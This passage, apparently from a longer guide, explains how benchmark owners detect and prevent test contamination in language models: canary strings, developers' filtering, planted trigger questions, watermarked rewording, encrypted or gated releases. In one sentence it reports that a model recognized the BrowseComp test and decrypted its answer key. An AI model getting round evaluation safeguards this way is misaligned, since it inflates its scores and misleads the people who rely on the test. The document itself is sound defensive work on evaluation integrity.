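After training, a tester can check for the string by asking the model to complete it with web search turned off. If the model's token probabilities are available, the tester can also compare the probability of the real code with those of random fakes. If the real code is more probable than all 999 fakes, the p-value is 0.001, by the same formula as in the order test.

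### Models that reproduce the BIG-bench canary

Several released models can write out the BIG-bench canary. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports this for GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* adds Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A model can't guess the string, so its training data must have contained it at least once.

A model's ability to reproduce a canary string doesn't prove that it was trained on test questions, because people also put the string in blog posts about AI evaluation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concludes from the string that Google probably trained Gemini 3 on a broad set of benchmark data. This may be true, but the string alone is weak evidence for it.

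The evidence about GPT-4 is much stronger. According to jmason.ie, GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi et al., 2023) also notes that OpenAI found BIG-bench too compromised to use.

A model that can't reproduce the canary may still have trained on the questions. If a developer removes every document with the string, the model never learns it, but any copies of the questions that lack the string stay in the training data.

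### Which developers filter by canary

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a report published with the model in November 2025, Anthropic writes that it drops documents containing the BIG-bench canary or a similar canary from the Alignment Research Center. It also drops documents that contain five or more exact question-answer pairs from a benchmark, or that share more than 40% of their 20-token runs with a benchmark. These rules could easily miss a web page with one exam question and a long discussion.

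Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, and Anthropic's public statements do not fully explain how. Formatting is one possible explanation. Anthropic writes that unusually formatted test documents can get past its filters, and they could also miss a canary string split by a line break.

Test questions got past the filters too. On a problem from AIME, an American maths competition, the model ended a faulty calculation with "27903 + 32768 = 237". The sum is 60,671, but 237 is the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic found that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by models had stayed in the training data. The company suggests that benchmark creators add canaries to their tests and that people who use the tests add them to models' responses.

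Dave Orr, an AI product manager at Google, confirmed that the company does not filter by canary string. According to *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Google searches for the contents of the tests instead. A commenter replying to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, who cites direct knowledge of Gemini, argues that this approach is stronger because it also catches questions quoted without the string.

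Searching training data for the test questions themselves probably works for famous benchmarks, but it requires a list of tests to look for, and a small medical or legal test may not be on it. Searching for canary strings requires no such list, but it misses every unmarked copy, so developers would do best to use both.

### Why canaries suit new questions better than question banks

MedQA's questions were on three preparation sites before the benchmark came out in 2020. A canary added today would mark the benchmark file and later copies of it, but not the preparation sites. Suppose one question appears on six pages of preparation sites and flashcards, in two papers, and in two marked copies of the benchmark file. A perfect canary filter would remove only the two marked copies out of ten. Jacovi and colleagues advise against building tests from web data that appears with its answers, because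 no protection added later can undo the exposure.

Copies also lose the string when the benchmark is the original source. A student who makes a flashcard copies the question but not the string. Language models do something similar when they restate questions in their reasoning, so a researcher who publishes that reasoning also publishes the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes a project that used a restricted-access benchmark and never stored the prompts it sent to models. A check before publication still found 5,669 matches with the question text in 198 files, because the models' reasoning repeated it.

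Filtering is also voluntary, and outsiders usually can't check it. A team that collects exam pages for a medical model may never have considered canaries, and anyone who wants to keep the questions can delete the string.

Canaries are more useful for newly written questions than for those taken from public banks, because the benchmark file is the first copy and every unchanged copy of it contains the marker. They take almost no effort to add, and they help developers who want to avoid the test do so even if they don't know it exists.

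Nusrat combines canaries with secret test questions. The practice questions are public, but a program generates the 1,200 test questions from a secret key. Nusrat also published a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes which questions are in the test. If the test questions leak, the program can generate a new set from a new key. This method works for dose calculations, where a program can change the numbers and recalculate the answer, but most questions about diagnosis need a human writer.

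### Planted questions with random answers

A canary depends on developers' cooperation, but planted questions can expose a developer who ignores the canary. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. The test's owner adds several extra questions containing a phrase such as "Go with your gut feeling" and marks the same randomly chosen option, say C, as correct for all of them. Each other phrase gets its own randomly chosen option. A model trained on the file tends to choose C whenever the phrase appears, whatever the question is.

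To check a model, the owner needs only its answers. For each phrase, the owner finds the option that the model chose most often. If it is the option assigned to that phrase, the phrase counts as activated. A model that never saw the file may have habits, such as choosing A when unsure, but these can't depend on the owner's random choices. With *K* options, each phrase therefore has a chance of 1/*K* of being activated by accident. With *B* phrases, the chance that at least *τ* are activated is

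Σ C(*B*, *i*) × (1/*K*)^*i* × (1 − 1/*K*)^(*B* − *i*), summed from *i* = *τ* to *B*

where C(*B*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* phrases out of *B*. For eight phrases and ten options, the chance of at least seven activations is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or about one in 1.4 million. Many medical exams have four options, which raises the chance to 0.00038, or one in 2,600. These figures are for a single model. If the owner checks 100 clean models, the chance of at least one false accusation could be as high as 3.8%.

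Cheng and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, before and after training them once on the marked data. The table shows how many of eight phrases were activated.

| Marked data | Models trained on it | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 7 to 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Big-Bench-Hard (difficult BIG-bench tasks) | 8 | 0 to 1 |
| Alpaca (open-ended requests) | 4 to 8 | 0 |
| MMLU-Pro, mixed with a larger set of other questions | 5 to 8 | 0 to 1 |

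A single phrase would not have been enough, because with only one in the MMLU-Pro data, two of the five clean models matched it by chance. But using more phrases can weaken the evidence. On Alpaca, Llama 2 activated four of eight phrases in one run, which would happen by chance 0.5% of the time, and four of six in another, which would happen 0.13% of the time. Cheng and colleagues found that fewer phrases generally work better for small tests, presumably because each phrase then has more questions.

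The leaks in these experiments were severe enough to raise Llama 2's accuracy on the ordinary MMLU-Pro questions from 16% to about 60%. Even the mixed training set had only 1.6 million tokens, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test the method at pretraining scale. A few copies of a test among billions of tokens might not activate enough phrases.

A developer could also notice the repeated phrases and delete the questions that contain them. The guarantee covers only false accusations, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the method catches every contaminated model. Users have to leave the planted questions out of the score, but publishing a list of them would make these questions easier to delete.

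### Watermarked wording

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide the marker in the wording of the questions. A language model rewrites each question before release. For each new token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The watermarking program raises the scores of the green tokens so that the model picks them more often. In one question, 73% of the tokens were green after rewriting, compared with 47% when the same model rewrote it without a watermark.

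A model trained on the rewritten questions becomes slightly more likely to predict green tokens. A tester can check for this by running the questions through the model and recording which token it predicts as most likely at each position. If the model was not trained on the questions, about half of these tokens should be green. In one contaminated model, about 53% of 47,000 tokens were green. That is about 1,410 more than half, or about 13 times the standard deviation expected by chance (√47,000 / 2, or 108).

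Sander and colleagues trained models with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, in which they inserted the rewritten questions 4, 8 or 16 times. They used 5,000 MMLU questions and both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. The table shows the p-value and, in brackets, the accuracy gain in points.

| Copies | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
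| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 0.000002 (+5.1) |
| 8 | 0.000003 (+9.5) | 0.00003 (+9.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | Below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | Below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | Below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The method detected every leak that added more than about 4 points. It missed the smallest gain, on ARC-Challenge, which was also the shortest test, at 64,000 tokens. The three clean results show nothing unusual, but three are too few to measure a false-positive rate, so that rate has to come from the theory. Sander and colleagues also describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model is uncontaminated, but a p-value doesn't measure that.

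*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that Sander and colleagues' test failed to detect contamination when the watermark was weaker and the training data contained four copies of the benchmark. The paper's own method detected it under the same conditions. In that method, the benchmark's owner makes several watermarked rewordings, publishes one and checks whether the model gives the published version a higher probability than the private ones. Sander and colleagues' test also loses power if the suspect model divides text into tokens differently from the model that rewrote the questions.

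Rewriting can damage questions. When two models rewrote a physics question, the smaller one garbled the problem, while the larger one kept it intact. In medicine, a rewording that changes a patient's age or the timing of a symptom could change the right answer, so a doctor would have to check every question.

Watermarks and planted questions suit leaks into different stages of training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model to reproduce only the answers, so it would not learn a watermark in the questions. Planted questions still work, because their marker is in the answer. The evidence for watermarks comes from pretraining, where nobody has yet tested planted questions.

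Neither method can protect a test that is already public, because a marked version can only identify models trained on that version. If MedQA's owners released a marked version now, a model trained on the original questions would pass both checks despite having learned the answers. Its training data would not have included the trigger phrases or the watermarked wording.

### Encryption, gated downloads and licenses

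Other protections are meant to keep questions out of a crawl. Jacovi and colleagues recommend putting the test in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. This stops crawlers, which collect readable text and do not normally enter passwords. Compression alone is not enough, because some crawlers unpack files. Dataset sites should also turn off their online preview, which would show the questions in plain text.

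Encryption with a public password can't stop a person from posting the decrypted questions or a model with web access from opening the file during a test. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) reports that a model recognized a web research test called BrowseComp and decrypted the answers.

Jacovi and colleagues add a "no derivatives" license, which allows people to share the encrypted file but not a decrypted copy. Some benchmark owners' terms of use also forbid training on the test. These rules give a careful company a reason to leave the test out of its training data, but they don't prevent anyone from training on it. If the benchmark was built from a question bank, the rules also don't apply to the preparation site where the questions first appeared.

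A gated download makes visitors prove they are human, or log in and accept conditions, before they see any files. *We built a tool to protect your dataset from simple scrapers* (Turner, 2025) describes a free tool that sets up such a page in less than 30 minutes. The tool combines a check for human visitors with terms of use, a canary and a file with instructions for crawlers to stay away. Turner warns that advanced scrapers can pass the check for a tiny fraction of a cent. A gate also can't stop someone who downloads the test legitimately from reposting it.

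Owners can also publish the questions but hide the answers. This keeps the official answer key out of training data, though a developer may have someone else answer the questions. It can also shift the problem to the development questions, when developers report results on those instead of submitting to the official leaderboard. Jacovi and colleagues looked at five such benchmarks and found that developers had done this for an average of 4.2 models per benchmark. Developers also do this with MedMCQA, whose development questions come with answers.

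### One test released in four ways

Suppose doctors write 300 new questions with four options each. A model answers a question correctly 75% of the time if it has never seen it and 95% of the time if it has trained on it. If the test is public, a crawler collects the file. A student also turns 60 of the questions into unmarked flashcards, which end up in training data too. One developer removes files containing the canary string from its training data, and another does not. The table shows their models' scores, excluding any planted questions.

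| Release | Developer who filters | Developer who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plain file | 95% | 95% |
| Canary in every question | 79% | 95% |
| Planted questions, no canary | 95% | 95% |
| Kept private | 75% | 75% |

With the plain file, both scores are 20 points too high. The owner could try an order test, but 300 questions provide little data for it.

If the test file contains a canary, the first developer removes the file but not the flashcards, so the model scores 95% on 60 questions and 75% on the other 240, or 79% overall. The extra 4 points would be hard to notice, since the margin of error for a score of 75% on 300 questions is about 5 points either way. The second developer's model may reproduce the canary, which would at least warn the benchmark's owner that the model was trained on the file.

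For the third release, the owner adds 30 planted questions, using six phrases with five questions each. If the owner accuses a model when at least five phrases are activated, the chance of falsely accusing a clean one is

6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ = 0.0046

or about one in 216. The planted questions do not lower either score, but they may show that both models trained on the file. They would not expose a model that had seen only the flashcards.

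An owner who has to publish the test files can combine these measures. A password keeps out simple crawlers, a canary string lets cooperative developers remove decrypted copies from their training data, and planted questions may expose developers who train on the files anyway.

Keeping the test private gives the right score for both models, but it has the usual drawbacks of held-out questions, including the need to send them to the developers of commercial models. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial with the Singapore AI Safety Institute and other partners that might solve that problem. The trial runs confidential tests on a Gemini model in a cryptographically protected environment, which is meant to prevent anyone from using the questions to improve later models.
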